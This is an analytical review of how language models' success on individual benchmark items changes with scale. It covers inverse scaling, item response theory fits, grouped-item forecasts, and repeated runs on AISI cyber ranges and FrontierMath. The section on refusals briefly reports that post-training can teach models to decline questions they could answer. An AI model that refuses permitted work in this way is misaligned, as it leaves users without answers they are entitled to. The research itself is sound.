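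Another safeguard is to measure difficulty without using any model's score. *CurveShift* (2026) does this with data from METR, which tests AI agents on tasks of different lengths. The paper groups the tasks by how long people take to complete them and compares the yearly change in success rate before and after the arrival of reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. The yearly gain rose from 6 to 37 percentage points on tasks of 15 to 60 minutes, and from 0.3 to 21 on tasks of more than four hours. On the shortest tasks, it fell from about 10 points to roughly zero as the success rate approached its ceiling.

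Most of this shift towards harder tasks can be explained without any change in the shape of the curves. If a single general ability rises steadily and each band has the same S-shaped curve at a different position, the band near the middle of its curve will always improve fastest. None of these bands got substantially worse, but they are averages plotted against release date, so single tasks within them may have.

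### When a model solves an easier problem instead

Some declines would plausibly survive a split of the models, because a model can learn the subject of a question before it learns to notice a word that reverses the answer. Wu and Lo illustrate this with a thermodynamics question containing the word "doesn't", which small models overlook. Suppose the smallest model knows no physics and gives each of four options a probability of 0.25. A somewhat larger one recognises the physics but misses "doesn't", so it gives 0.70 to an option that would be right without that word and 0.10 to each of the others. A still larger model takes the word into account and gives 0.70 to the right option. The right option's probability falls from 0.25 to 0.10 and then rises to 0.70, although each model knows more physics than the one before.

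A question with two options makes the arithmetic simple. Let a be the chance that the model would correctly answer the question without its "not", and n the chance that it takes the "not" into account. If the two are independent, it answers the actual question correctly when it gets both parts right or both wrong:

p = an + (1 - a)(1 - n) = 1/2 + 2(a - 1/2)(n - 1/2).

If a is above one half, p stays below one half until n passes one half. Until then, learning more facts makes the result worse.

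| Model | Knows the fact (a) | Notices the "not" (n) | Answers correctly (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.32 |
| 3 | 0.85 | 0.20 | 0.29 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 5 | 0.97 | 0.90 | 0.88 |

In these invented figures, both skills improve at every step, yet success falls and then recovers. Success on a single item can therefore follow a smooth U-shaped curve without a sudden change in either skill. Under greedy decoding, the same item could go from solved to failed and back to solved, with each change happening in one step.

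The best evidence that such declines occur comes from the Inverse Scaling Prize, a contest for tasks on which larger models do worse, described in *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023). The organisers tested the submissions on models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind, trained with about 10^18 to 10^23 FLOP, and held some of the models back so that entrants couldn't tailor their tasks to them. They awarded prizes to 11 of the 99 submissions.

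One winner, NeQA, consists of ordinary questions with "not" added after "is", much like the thermodynamics example. In Sig Figs, the model has to round a value to a given number of significant figures, and the wrong option is the value rounded to that many decimal places. McKenzie and colleagues call the easier problem in such items a distractor task.

The other explanations also involve something that leads a model away from the right answer. In Resisting Correction, the model has to repeat a sentence that contains a mistake, such as "prios" for "priors", and larger models correct it more often. In Hindsight Neglect, the model judges whether a bet was worth taking. In the prompt's examples, good bets win and bad bets lose, but in the final question a good bet loses or a bad bet wins, so a model that has learned to judge by the outcome answers incorrectly.

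These results are averages over hundreds or thousands of examples, but a task's average accuracy can fall only if models do worse on some of its items. Entrants wrote whole tasks around a rule, and the organisers checked the results on models the entrants could not test, so the declines did not come from sorting items by score. The contest does not show how common such items are, because entrants were looking for them.

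Wei, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped*, tested the eleven tasks on Google's PaLM models. The largest has 540 billion parameters and took about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly five times as much as the largest contest model. As model size increased, performance fell and then rose on six tasks, kept getting worse on four, and improved throughout on one. They suggest that small models can do neither the distractor task nor the real one, medium-sized models can do only the distractor task, and large models can ignore it. They call this explanation speculative and did not test it.

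The recoveries were often incomplete. On several tasks, the largest PaLM model did no better than the smallest, and on NeQA even the best model scored close to what guessing would give. Each curve also covers only four PaLM sizes, with one training run per size. NeQA has 300 items, so the standard error of a score near 50% is about 2.9 percentage points, and a shallow dip on that task could be due to chance.

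The prompt also changed the shape of the curves. Accuracy had kept falling with model size on four tasks. When Wei and colleagues added one solved example to the prompt, the curve became U-shaped on three of them and flat on the fourth. When the example also included step-by-step reasoning, accuracy on NeQA rose with size throughout, and nearly every answer was correct at every size on Modus Tollens, where the model has to infer that P is false from "if P then Q" and "Q is false". With step-by-step reasoning, they also scored written answers by exact match instead of comparing option probabilities, so part of the change may come from the scoring.

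An average over training runs can also be U-shaped because fewer runs succeed at intermediate model sizes, as in Zhao and colleagues' counting experiment. Wei and colleagues had only one run per size, so their results can't rule this out.

### What happens on these tasks with newer models

Results on the original contest tasks are sparse for models after GPT-4. OpenAI's technical report shows GPT-4 reversing the decline on Hindsight Neglect, but on an example from Resisting Correction, McKenzie and colleagues show it still correcting the spelling error it should have repeated. Nobody seems to have published results on all eleven tasks for the leading models of 2025 and 2026. These models probably solve many of the tasks, because they usually reason before they answer, and reasoning removed most of the declines that Wei and colleagues examined.

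More reasoning does not reliably help, however. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* (2025) presents tasks on which accuracy falls as a model uses more computation to answer. Computation per answer is separate from model scale, so accuracy on an item can rise with one and fall with the other.

Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025), in *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, compared the probabilities that language models assign to unlikely and impossible sentences. In one pair, the unlikely sentence was "the car was given a parking ticket by the explorer", and the impossible one ended instead in "brake", which, unlike "explorer", is related to cars. On pairs with this kind of distractor, none of the models tested did better than chance, including those from the Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families, and some smaller models outperformed larger ones of the same family.

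They then tested ten sizes of Pythia at 20 points in training. Accuracy on these pairs never rose above chance, and the larger models tended to get worse as training continued. Accuracy generally improved on the other kinds of sentence pair. This supports the distractor explanation, because the pairs without improvement are the ones in which the impossible word fits the topic and the possible one does not. The small differences between sizes are weaker evidence, since a score near 50% on 154 English pairs has a standard error of about four percentage points.

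All of these models had only been pretrained, and the test compared sentence probabilities without asking a question. A model may give the sentence about the brake a higher probability and still answer "no" when asked whether brakes can issue parking tickets.

### Wrong answer keys and common mistakes

A falling curve can also mean that the answer key is wrong. McKenzie and colleagues note that simple true-or-false questions with the labels swapped would almost certainly show inverse scaling. To rule this out, they had people answer at least 50 examples per task, and their answers matched the labels 98% to 100% of the time.

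Success on an item with a wrong answer key falls as models improve, as it does on the GSM8K problem with the wrong listed answer. It then stays low, so wrong keys explain lasting declines better than they explain U-shaped curves. If a much larger model starts matching a wrong key again, it may have memorised the benchmark's answers.

Even a small share of wrong answer keys could matter when an evaluator sorts questions by score. If 3% of MMLU's keys were wrong, that would be about 420 questions. If they all fell into the hardest of Wu and Lo's ten groups, they would make up 30% of it. The actual share would be lower, because a wrong key doesn't lower the scores of models that can only guess. Checking the keys in the hardest group would still take little work, and it would show how much of the group's low score comes from the models' mistakes rather than from wrong keys.

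Success can also fall on items with correct keys because models learn common human mistakes. Pretraining teaches a model to predict what people write. If 70% of the texts that complete a certain sentence repeat a misconception, an ideal predictor gives the misconception a probability of 0.7, while a model too small to have learned it gives a lower one. *Inverse Scaling in Test-Time Compute* cites earlier findings that larger models repeated more falsehoods on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people answer wrongly. Wei and colleagues list TruthfulQA among the tasks on which performance later recovered. Performance can recover if a larger model can infer from the context that the user wants the true answer rather than the usual one.

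### Refusals and long answers

Post-training, the fine-tuning that turns a pretrained model into an assistant, can change how often a model answers at all. *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, *Nature*, 2024) sorted the answers of the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families into correct, incorrect and avoidant. Early models often avoided the question. Larger models with more post-training much more often gave a plausible wrong answer instead, and they still made errors on items people find easy.

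This finding concerns reliability and does not imply that success on those items fell. Suppose an early model answers an item correctly 30% of the time, answers incorrectly 10% of the time and otherwise declines, while a later model always answers and is right half the time. The success rate rises from 30% to 50%, but the rate of wrong answers also rises, from 10% to 50%. If a correct answer earns a point and a wrong answer loses one, the average score on the item falls from 0.2 to 0.

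Post-training can also lower the success rate if it teaches a model to decline questions it could have answered. An item with an 80% pass rate drops to 40% if the model starts refusing half the time. To distinguish this from lost knowledge, an evaluator has to record refusals separately from wrong answers and sample the item before and after post-training.

Long answers may also cause accuracy to fall with scale on some items. *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* (Hakim, 2026) tested 31 models with 0.5 to 405 billion parameters on 1,485 problems from five benchmarks and found 115 on which small models outperformed large ones. On these problems, the large models' answers averaged 202 tokens and the small models' 127. Hakim then told three small and four large models to answer the same problems briefly. The large models' accuracy rose from 40.2% to 66.5%,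 while the small models' fell from 84.4% to 81.3%.

Hakim concludes that the large models could already solve these problems but failed because their answers were too long. However, the problems were chosen because large models failed them under the original prompt, so any change of prompt would probably have raised those models' scores. Testing a rewording that didn't mention length would show how much of the 26-point gain was due to brevity. The selection favoured the small models, yet they lost only three points, which somewhat supports Hakim's explanation. Two of the four "large" models have 32 and 67 billion parameters, which puts them below Hakim's own threshold of 70 billion for a large model.

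### How common are such items?

The available counts use different units and different definitions of getting worse. *On the Limits of Scale* (2026) counts subtasks on which a larger model scores below a smaller one from the same family, using models that take images as well as text. On 13 subtasks, this happened in at least three of the four families tested. On one of these, which requires combining several views of a scene, it happened in all four.

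| Source | What counts as getting worse | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Zhong and colleagues | An item's success probability across retrained BERT networks falls from the smallest size to the largest | At least about 4% of MNLI items |
| Hakim | Small models have a higher average accuracy on a problem than large ones | 7.7% of 1,485 problems |
| BIG-bench, as Hakim reports | A whole task shows inverse scaling | 12 of 204 tasks |
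| McKenzie and colleagues | A submitted task shows a decline convincing enough for a prize | 11 of 99 submissions |
| *On the Limits of Scale* | A larger model does worse on a subtask than a smaller one of its family | 13 subtasks in at least three families, 29 more in exactly two |

Only the BERT figure is a share of individual items adjusted for chance, and it comes from small classifiers. Hakim's 7.7% looks like the closest equivalent for generative models, but it could be far from the true share. If twenty small models and five large ones each had a 60% chance of solving a problem, the small ones would still score at least 20 percentage points higher about a quarter of the time. Hakim used the same answers to select the 115 problems and to measure their average gap of 28.4 points, so the gap is also inflated. The cut-off is unclear too, because the stated rule counts any advantage for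 the small models, yet 253 of the 1,485 problems fall into none of the reported categories.

The share also varied by benchmark in Hakim's data, from 3.9% on MMLU's science and mathematics questions to 11.3% on BoolQ. BoolQ questions have only two possible answers, so lucky guesses may explain part of the difference.

None of these figures gives the share of items that get worse and then recover. Wei and colleagues' six tasks out of eleven come closest, but those are whole tasks that people had chosen because performance on them declined. Counting such items requires at least three model sizes, and noise can easily produce the same pattern. If an item has a 50% chance of success at every size, single answers from three models will be right, then wrong, then right one time in eight. If 30% of a benchmark's items were like this, nearly 4% of all its items would seem to get worse and then recover,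 even though scale had no effect on them.

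## Curves fitted to thousands of items and many models

Results on a benchmark's other items can help show whether a dip on one item is real or due to chance, because a failure is more surprising from a model that solves most similar items. Item response theory (IRT) uses this information by fitting all the models and items together.

### Estimating abilities and items together

The usual IRT model applies the logistic curve from the first section, with a model's ability θ in place of its scale:

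ln(p/(1 - p)) = d(θ - z).

The invented table below gives the pass rates of three models on four items, with the values of z and d that fit them.

| | Ability θ | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | -1 | 27% | 12% | 5% | 50% |
| Model B | 0 | 50% | 27% | 50% | 20% |
| Model C | 1 | 73% | 50% | 95% | 60% |
| Difficulty z | | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1.3 |
| Discrimination d | | 1 | 1 | 3 | 0.2 |

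Items 1 and 2 have equally steep curves, but item 2 is harder. Item 3 is as hard as item 1, and its curve is three times as steep. Item 4 does not fit the model, because its pass rate falls and then rises. The fitting program still returns a difficulty and a discrimination for it, but these describe a shallow, steadily rising curve.

Nobody knows the models' abilities in advance, so a program can first guess them from the models' overall scores, fit each item's z and d to those guesses, re-estimate the abilities from the fitted items, and repeat until the estimates stop changing much. Steeper items affect the ability estimates more. For example, suppose two new models each answer items 1, 2 and 3 once, and one misses only item 2 while the other misses only item 3. The first has an estimated ability of 0.9 and the second has an estimated ability of -0.1.

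The units of ability are arbitrary. Doubling every θ and z and halving every d leaves all the predictions unchanged, so researchers have to fix the scale, for example by assuming that abilities have a standard deviation of 1. They therefore cannot interpret a discrimination of 3 in terms of compute until they measure how fast ability rises with compute. A simpler version, the Rasch model, gives every item the same discrimination and therefore the same transition width, so it cannot be used to identify which items are sharp.

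### A curve in compute for each item

*Item Response Scaling Laws* applies this method to 6,612 checkpoints and 37,682 questions from ten multiple-choice benchmarks. The checkpoints come from the DataDecide project, which trained models of 14 sizes, from 4 million to 1 billion parameters, on 25 different mixtures of training data. The researchers estimated each question's difficulty and discrimination from models trained on five of the mixtures. They then estimated the abilities of models trained on the other 20 mixtures, using only 50 questions per benchmark.

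Each entry in their main table is a probability instead of a right-or-wrong mark. The researchers fitted the logistic curve with a loss based on the beta distribution, which describes values between 0 and 1, and called the method Beta-IRT. In simulations with 100 questions, the Rasch version recovered the items' difficulties almost perfectly from two simulated models, whereas right-or-wrong marks required at least 64 models. The simulations show how much information a probability carries, but they do not test the curve's shape, because the researchers generated the data from logistic curves with very little noise. Two models also cannot test the shape when each item has its own freely fitted discrimination, because a logistic curve can then pass exactly through any two probabilities between 0 and 1.

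The probability is the likelihood of the correct answer's text, adjusted for its length in characters, rather than the chance that the model gets the item right. If the adjustment takes the usual form, a 20-character answer with a log-likelihood of -10 has a value of exp(-10/20), or 0.61, although the likelihood of the whole text is only 0.00005. A rise from 10% to 90% on such a curve means that the answer's surprisal falls from 3.3 bits per character to 0.15. Because the measure leaves out the wrong options, the model may start to get the item right at any point in this rise, or at none.

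The researchers found that ability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute. If x is the base-10 logarithm of compute and ability is ax + b, an item's curve becomes

ln(p/(1 - p)) = d(ax + b - z).

Its midpoint is at x = (z - b)/a, and its transition width is 4.4/(da) factors of ten in compute. For example, an item with d = 1.5 has a width of 5.9 if ability rises by 0.5 for each factor of ten in compute, and a width of 1.5 if ability rises by 2.

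The paper does not report the slope a, so widths can't be calculated from the published numbers. Refitting the data with the released code should supply the slope. The ratio of two items' widths on the same benchmark is still known, because a cancels out. On ARC-Challenge, the discriminations have a standard deviation of 0.61. If their mean were 1, an item one standard deviation below it would have a transition about four times as wide as an item one standard deviation above it. On BoolQ, where the standard deviation is 0.14, the same comparison gives a ratio of 1.3.

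The straight line suggests that most of a benchmark's items did not jump at the same scale, because the estimated ability would have jumped there too. Ability could still rise steadily if items jumped at different scales. The researchers fitted the line only to the final checkpoint of each model size, because the learning-rate schedule makes compute a poor guide to progress in the middle of a run.

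### Where the method failed to predict

The practical test was to use smaller models to predict which of two data mixtures would produce the more accurate 1-billion-parameter model. The usual method fits one curve to predict the loss on the correct answers from compute, and a second to predict benchmark performance from that loss.

| Benchmarks | Result for Beta-IRT |
|---|---|
| ARC-Easy, ARC-Challenge, MMLU | About as accurate as the ordinary fit to likelihoods |
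| CommonsenseQA, OpenBookQA, PIQA, SocialIQA | More accurate than the ordinary fits |
| BoolQ, HellaSwag, WinoGrande | No useful trend |

*Item Response Scaling Laws* attributes the failures to items that are too similar. Item difficulties have a standard deviation of 0.19 on BoolQ, compared with 0.55 on ARC-Challenge. But similarity alone doesn't fully explain the failures. For right-or-wrong answers, the information an item provides about ability is d²p(1 - p), where d is the item's discrimination and p is the probability of a right answer, so identical items with high discrimination would measure ability very well near their shared midpoint. The items would also need to have shallow curves, or difficulties far from the abilities of the models tested. Shallow curves are plausible, since the heat maps for BoolQ and HellaSwag show almost no gradient from weak to strong models.

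The researchers split each benchmark into an easy and a hard half and estimated the models' abilities from the easy half alone. With those abilities, the fitted curves closely reproduced the hard half's average curve. Abilities estimated from ARC-Easy also closely reproduced the average curve for ARC-Challenge.

A smaller experiment used real pass rates from 12 models that each answered 120 questions up to 2,500 times. Pass rates are closer to what most readers mean by success, but the experiment has little bearing on sharpness because the models come from several families and have no common compute axis. The main results also use the Rasch version, which gives all the items on a benchmark the same width, and the researchers removed questions with extremely low pass rates.

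### Grouping items with similar pass rates

In *Unveiling Downstream Performance Scaling of LLMs*, Xu, Chen and colleagues (2025) used models' results to group the items before pooling them, rather than fitting a logistic curve to every item. They trained nine models with 122 million to 70 billion parameters on the same mixture of data, and used the eight smaller ones to predict the accuracy of the largest. The 70-billion-parameter model took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, roughly 27 times as much as the next largest.

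Each small model answered every item 100 times. To reduce noise from the most recent training data, the researchers repeated this with the checkpoints just before and after each model and averaged the three pass rates. The averages for one item, in order of model size, form its difficulty vector. For most items, these averages rose steadily with model size, although the paper does not give the share of items.

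A sampling setting probably made many of these curves steeper. The models sampled with a top-p of 0.7, which keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of at least 70%. Suppose an item has a one-token answer and a single plausible rival. The model never produces the right answer while its probability is 30% or less. Above that, the pass rate jumps to about 30% and rises with the probability until both reach 70%, when the pass rate jumps to 100%. If the underlying probability follows a logistic curve, the measured transition is only about two-fifths as wide as under ordinary sampling.

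The prediction has four steps:

1. Group items with similar difficulty vectors. Each group must have at least ten items, and none may lie too far from the group's centre.
2. Fit the curve g + (1 - g)exp(-aC^-b - c) to each group's average accuracy, where C is compute. This is the gradual law from the theory section with a floor g for guessing and a ceiling set by c.
3. Keep only the groups whose fitted curves rise clearly and have a high enough ceiling, and extend those curves to the large model.
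4. Convert the predicted accuracy on the items that remain into accuracy on the whole benchmark, using the relation between the two in other models.

Grouping matters because the law describes the average loss, while accuracy depends on the average probability. Two items with losses of 1 and 3 have probabilities of 0.37 and 0.05, which average 0.21, but the average loss of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.14. The gap shrinks as the items become more alike. (The correction term in the paper's theorem would give 0.39 for this pair, apparently because it uses the variance of the losses where the preceding lemma uses the variance of the probabilities.)

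Averaged over eight benchmarks, the predictions were off by 1.55 percentage points, with a maximum error of 2.68. A single exponential curve per benchmark had an average error of 3.10 and a maximum of 6.00. Much of the advantage came from the last step, in which the researchers used results from Qwen2-72B, an existing model that scored close to the target on most of the benchmarks. Without this step, the average error was 2.65. The groups also transferred less well to a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only part of its network for each token. The average error on that model was 3.11, with a maximum of 8.11, compared with an average of 3.95 for the single curve.

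In the appendix, Xu and colleagues describe the vectors used for grouping as having nine numbers, but there were only eight small models. If the ninth number came from the target, the grouping used results it was supposed to help predict. This may be a slip, because they state in the main text that they left the target out.

### The items that did not fit

The method excludes three sets of items before it extends any curve. Before grouping, it removes items that every small model failed on every attempt, because their results don't indicate when success will begin. It also excludes outliers, which don't resemble enough other items, and whole groups whose curves are too flat or have too low a ceiling.

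| Benchmark | Outliers | Items left for extrapolation |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (harder exam questions) | 4.4% | 94% |
| MATH | 6.3% | 77% |
| BIG-Bench Hard (difficult BIG-bench tasks) | 33.6% | 53% |

On MATH, many of the excluded items were ones that the 12-billion-parameter model almost never solved. On BIG-Bench Hard, some questions had pass rates that went up and down with little overall gain. An item with a smooth but unusual curve would also fit no group, so an outlier's curve is not necessarily sharp or non-monotonic. Still, the outliers are the first items to check for abrupt changes or dips, and the forecast uses the others.

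Even the grouped items may have less smooth curves than their group averages. The rules allow a distance of up to 0.3 between an item and the centre of its group, so an item's pass rate at one model size can differ from the group's by up to 30 percentage points. Xu and colleagues acknowledge that when the target model has only around 10 billion parameters, methods that extrapolate each item separately, such as PassUntil, tend to predict better. Models below that size solve too few items for the items to be sorted reliably.

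### Items that switch once in the Qwen3 family

Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *STEM*, looked for items that every model below some size gets wrong and every model from that size upwards gets right. They tested eight Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 235 billion parameters on six benchmarks, and recorded each answer as right, wrong or invalid. Such items can be used to place a new model within the family with little testing, because a model of middling ability should solve the items that small models get right and fail those that only the largest models get right.

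| Benchmark | Items that break the pattern | Items that fit it |
|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 13.2% | 86.8% |
| MMLU | 37.7% | 62.3% |
| MATH | 41.9% | 58.1% |
| MMLU-Pro | 47.9% | 52.1% |
| SuperGPQA (graduate-level questions in 285 disciplines) | 53.2% | 46.8% |
| GPQA | 65.9% | 34.2% |

The last column overstates the number of switches, because it includes items that all eight models solved and items that none did. The benchmark scores give a lower limit on the share of items that switched exactly once. On GSM8K, the smallest model solved 32.9% of the items and the largest failed 4.5%, so at least 86.8 - 32.9 - 4.5, or about 49%, switched exactly once. The same calculation gives at least 28% for MATH and almost zero for the other four benchmarks. The paper's appendix lists the share of "intermediate" items on each benchmark, but those figures match the difference between the largest and smallest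 models' official scores, so they are not counts of items.

Many of the GSM8K switches depend on the test conditions. Accuracy here rose from 32.9% for the model with 0.6 billion parameters to 78.9% for the one with 1.7 billion. In the official results, which used worked examples and step-by-step reasoning, it rose from 59.6% to 75.4%. The smaller model therefore solved at least a quarter of all the items under the official conditions but failed them here.

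Hu, Jiang and colleagues suggest that an item breaks the pattern because a small model memorised it from contaminated training data. Chance is a simpler explanation for many of these items. If eight models guessed independently among four options, 85% of the items would break the pattern, which is more than the 66% on GPQA. Ordering the models by size also causes some breaks, because a larger model can be less accurate than a smaller one. Accuracy on MATH fell from 81.4% for the model with 8 billion parameters to 75.3% for the one with 14 billion, so at least 6% of the items went from right to wrong at that step.

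### Can one answer per size show a sharp change?

Suppose an item's pass rate rises gradually across the eight sizes: 5%, 15%, 30%, 45%, 55%, 70%, 85% and 95%. If each model answers the item once, there is a 34% chance that the eight marks switch only once, from wrong to right, or are all right or all wrong. An item whose pass rate goes straight from 0% to 100% always produces one of these patterns. If a benchmark had equal numbers of both kinds of item, a quarter of the items with these patterns would be gradual ones, and no one could identify them from the marks.

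The paper does not describe repeated sampling. If the models used greedy decoding, a clean switch would be repeatable, but it could still come from a slowly rising margin.

Hu, Jiang and colleagues tested LLaMA3-8B, a model from another family, on the selected items. Its accuracy was about 34 percentage points lower on the items that Qwen3 models first solve at 1.7 billion parameters than on those that even the smallest Qwen3 model solves. A difference that large suggests that broadly the same items are harder for both families. To find out which items have a sharp change in success rate, an evaluator would have to sample the selected items many times at the model sizes just before and after the change from failure to success.

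### A larger public table

Researchers can fit item curves using the Wide-scale Item Level Dataset (WILD), which Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026) describe in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*. It contains about 7.1 million results, from 65 models on 109,564 items across 163 tasks, and anyone can download it from Hugging Face. The models come from 26 organisations and range from half a billion parameters to large commercial systems. The team tested all of them with the same software, so differences between evaluation programs should not distort the curves. An earlier collection they list has 5,055 models, but that count includes variants of the same model.

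WILD has one right-or-wrong mark for each model and item. It leaves out models built for extended reasoning. Many commercial developers do not publish their training compute, so most analyses will have to plot success against estimated ability rather than compute. Items that every model in a training set solves or fails are no use for fitting, so the team removed them before fitting the rest.

One factor explains almost 70% of the variation in the results, and up to three are distinguishable from noise. The additional factors can make an abrupt change look gradual. If an item flips abruptly at a certain level of mathematical skill, and models with the same general ability differ in that skill, then the item's curve against general ability looks gradual because some models solve it at a much lower general ability than others. Krumdick and colleagues found that a version with several abilities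 generally predicted performance on unseen tasks better than a version with one, especially when the new model had answered more than a few dozen items.

### What a good average fit can hide

Both the usual logistic curve and the curves for grouped items assume a smooth rise. The logistic curve can be steep enough to fit items where success rises abruptly, but with a positive discrimination it cannot have a dip, a plateau halfway up or two separate jumps. A good average fit is poor evidence that items lack these features, because the fitting procedure itself produces much of the agreement between curve and data.

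The training equations in Krumdick and colleagues' appendix show why. A residual is the difference between an observed result and the fitted probability. For right-or-wrong marks, an item's best-fitting difficulty makes its residuals sum to zero across all the models. In the Rasch model, if nothing else constrains the abilities, their best-fitting values likewise make each model's predicted score equal its actual score. Both results hold whatever the shape of the items' true curves.

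Item 4 in the first table is an example. With the abilities held fixed, the best-fitting logistic curve misses the dip entirely, yet its residuals, listed below, add up to zero.

| | Observed | Fitted | Residual | Residual in standard errors, with 100 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 50% | 38% | +12 points | +2.4 |
| Model B | 20% | 43% | -23 points | -4.7 |
| Model C | 60% | 48% | +12 points | +2.3 |

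A high correlation between predicted and observed probabilities has a similar weakness. *Item Response Scaling Laws* reports strong correlations on held-out models for all ten benchmarks, but each correlation pools many items. If the items' average probabilities have a standard deviation of 0.2, and each item varies around its own average with a standard deviation of 0.05, then predicting each item's average for every model, regardless of scale, gives a correlation of 0.97.

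### Checks on single items

Squaring each residual, measured in standard errors, and adding up the squares for each item tests the fit directly. The total for item 4 is 33. With three models and two fitted numbers, if the logistic curve were right, the total would average about 1 and exceed 3.8 only one time in twenty, so the curve is clearly wrong for this item. If each model had answered 10 times instead of 100, the same percentages would give a total of 3.3, and the dip could be due to chance.

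When answers are marked only right or wrong, an evaluator has to group models of similar ability and compare each group's success rate with the curve. Dividing WILD's 65 models into five groups leaves 13 in each. A success rate near 50% would have a standard error of 14 percentage points, so only large departures from the curve would be visible on a single item. Testing all 109,564 items at the usual 5% level would flag about 5,500 by chance, and the evaluator would have to correct for that.

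The pattern of the residuals indicates what is wrong with the curve:

| True curve of the item | Where the logistic fit goes wrong |
|---|---|
| A dip in the middle | Too high in the middle, too low at both ends |
| A jump between two plateaus | Too high just before the jump, too low just after |
| The gradual law exp(-cN^-a) | Too low in the middle, too high at both ends |

A more demanding check is to fit three curves to each item: a logistic curve, one that can take any shape but never falls, and one with no restrictions. The evaluator then compares how well they predict results for models left out of the fit. If the unrestricted curve predicts best, the item probably has a real dip. If the curve that never falls beats the logistic one, the item may have a jump or a plateau. The evaluator should estimate each model's ability from other items, because an item that helps set the ability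 scale will seem to fit it better than it does. The evaluator should also leave out whole training runs, because neighbouring checkpoints are not independent.

The published checks don't fully test how well the curves fit individual items. *Item Response Scaling Laws* plots the fitted curve and the observed probabilities for one randomly chosen question per benchmark, and gives no fit statistics for the others. Xu and colleagues compared several formulas, but on groups of items. They found that dropping the floor for guessing raised the extrapolation error on BIG-Bench Hard from 0.5 to 10.4 percentage points. Hu, Jiang and colleagues checked every item for reversals, but didn't estimate how many would occur by chance. Krumdick and colleagues predicted results on held-out items, but judged the predictions mainly by the average error on each task.

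The DataDecide results would allow a much stronger test. They contain likelihoods for every question at 14 model sizes and 25 data mixtures, so a dip caused by the item itself, rather than by a single unlucky run, should recur in other mixtures at a similar level of model ability.

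## Single tasks attempted repeatedly by recent frontier models

The strongest models of 2025 and 2026 are mostly missing from the results researchers have used to fit item curves. Their developers rarely disclose training compute, and a new version often has different post-training, longer reasoning and better tools as well as any change in size. Evaluators therefore can't plot these models' success on an item against scale, but they can give successive versions the same task several times and count the successes.

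### A 32-step network attack

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models on The Last Ones, a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, from reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that the attack would take a person 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it. A month later, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* added results for a newer checkpoint of the same model and for OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

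| Model | Attempts that finished all 32 steps | 95% interval for the success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0 of 10 | 0% to 31% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5 | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The doubling from 3 to 6 is weak evidence of improvement on this item. If both checkpoints had the same success rate, a gap of three or more successes in either direction would occur about 37% of the time. Reliably distinguishing a true rate of 30% from one of 60% would take about 40 attempts per checkpoint. The gap between Opus 4.6 and the newer checkpoint is stronger evidence of a difference, since a gap that large would occur only about 1% of the time if their success rates were the same.

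Partial credit makes the change look smaller. Opus 4.6 completed an average of 16 steps and the April version of Mythos Preview completed 22, so a score based on steps rises from 50% to 69%, while the share of finished attempts rises from 0% to 30%. Mythos Preview's three finished attempts account for 96 of its roughly 220 steps, so its seven other attempts averaged just under 18. Much of its lead in average steps therefore came from the finished attempts, although leaving out Opus 4.6's three best attempts would lower Opus 4.6's average too.

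A simple chain shows how the two measures can diverge. Suppose that each step succeeds with probability q and that the first failure ends the attempt. The chance of finishing is q^32, and the average number of completed steps is

q(1 - q^32)/(1 - q).

An average of 16 completed steps corresponds to a success rate per step of q = 0.953, and an average of 22 to q = 0.976. This small increase would raise the chance of finishing the whole chain from 22% to 46%. The observed counts, 0 and 3 out of 10, are lower than these rates predict, but chance could explain the difference. The counts would also fit a chain in which some late steps are harder than the rest.

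These results are for attempts of up to 100 million tokens. AISI found that Mythos Preview was still making progress at that limit, so its success rate would probably be higher with a higher one. The simulated network also had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alerts, so it was easier to attack than a well-defended company.

Results on AISI's other simulated network, Cooling Tower, also changed over the same month. The April version of Mythos Preview never completed it, and AISI reports that the newer checkpoint did so in 3 of 10 attempts. AISI cautions that later versions of one model can change its assessment of what the best systems can do. Because both versions have the same name, an item curve plotted against model names would put both results at the same position on the model axis.

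### FrontierMath problems solved in only some runs

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, has data on more items and more runs. Its FrontierMath benchmark consists of original problems written by mathematicians, divided into Tiers 1 to 3 and a much harder Tier 4. The answers are typically large integers or complicated expressions, so lucky guesses are rare.

For *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025), Epoch AI ran GPT-5 on the 290 private problems of Tiers 1 to 3 a total of 32 times. One run solved 85 problems on average, two runs solved 101 between them, and all 32 runs solved 134. These totals reveal how consistent the model was, because for an item with pass rate p,

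pass@2 - pass@1 = [1 - (1 - p)²] - p = p(1 - p).

On average, a second run adds half as many solved problems as the number on which two runs disagree. GPT-5 solved 85 problems in one run and 101 in two, so two runs disagreed on average on 2 × (101 - 85) = 32 problems, or 11% of the set. ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI system that could also search the web, went from 80 problems in one run to 99 in two, which implies disagreement on 13%. BERT networks retrained with different seeds disagreed at about the same rate, but for GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent the same model produced both sets of answers.

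At least 49 problems were solved in some GPT-5 runs and failed in others. Across the 134 problems with at least one success, the average pass rate was 63%.

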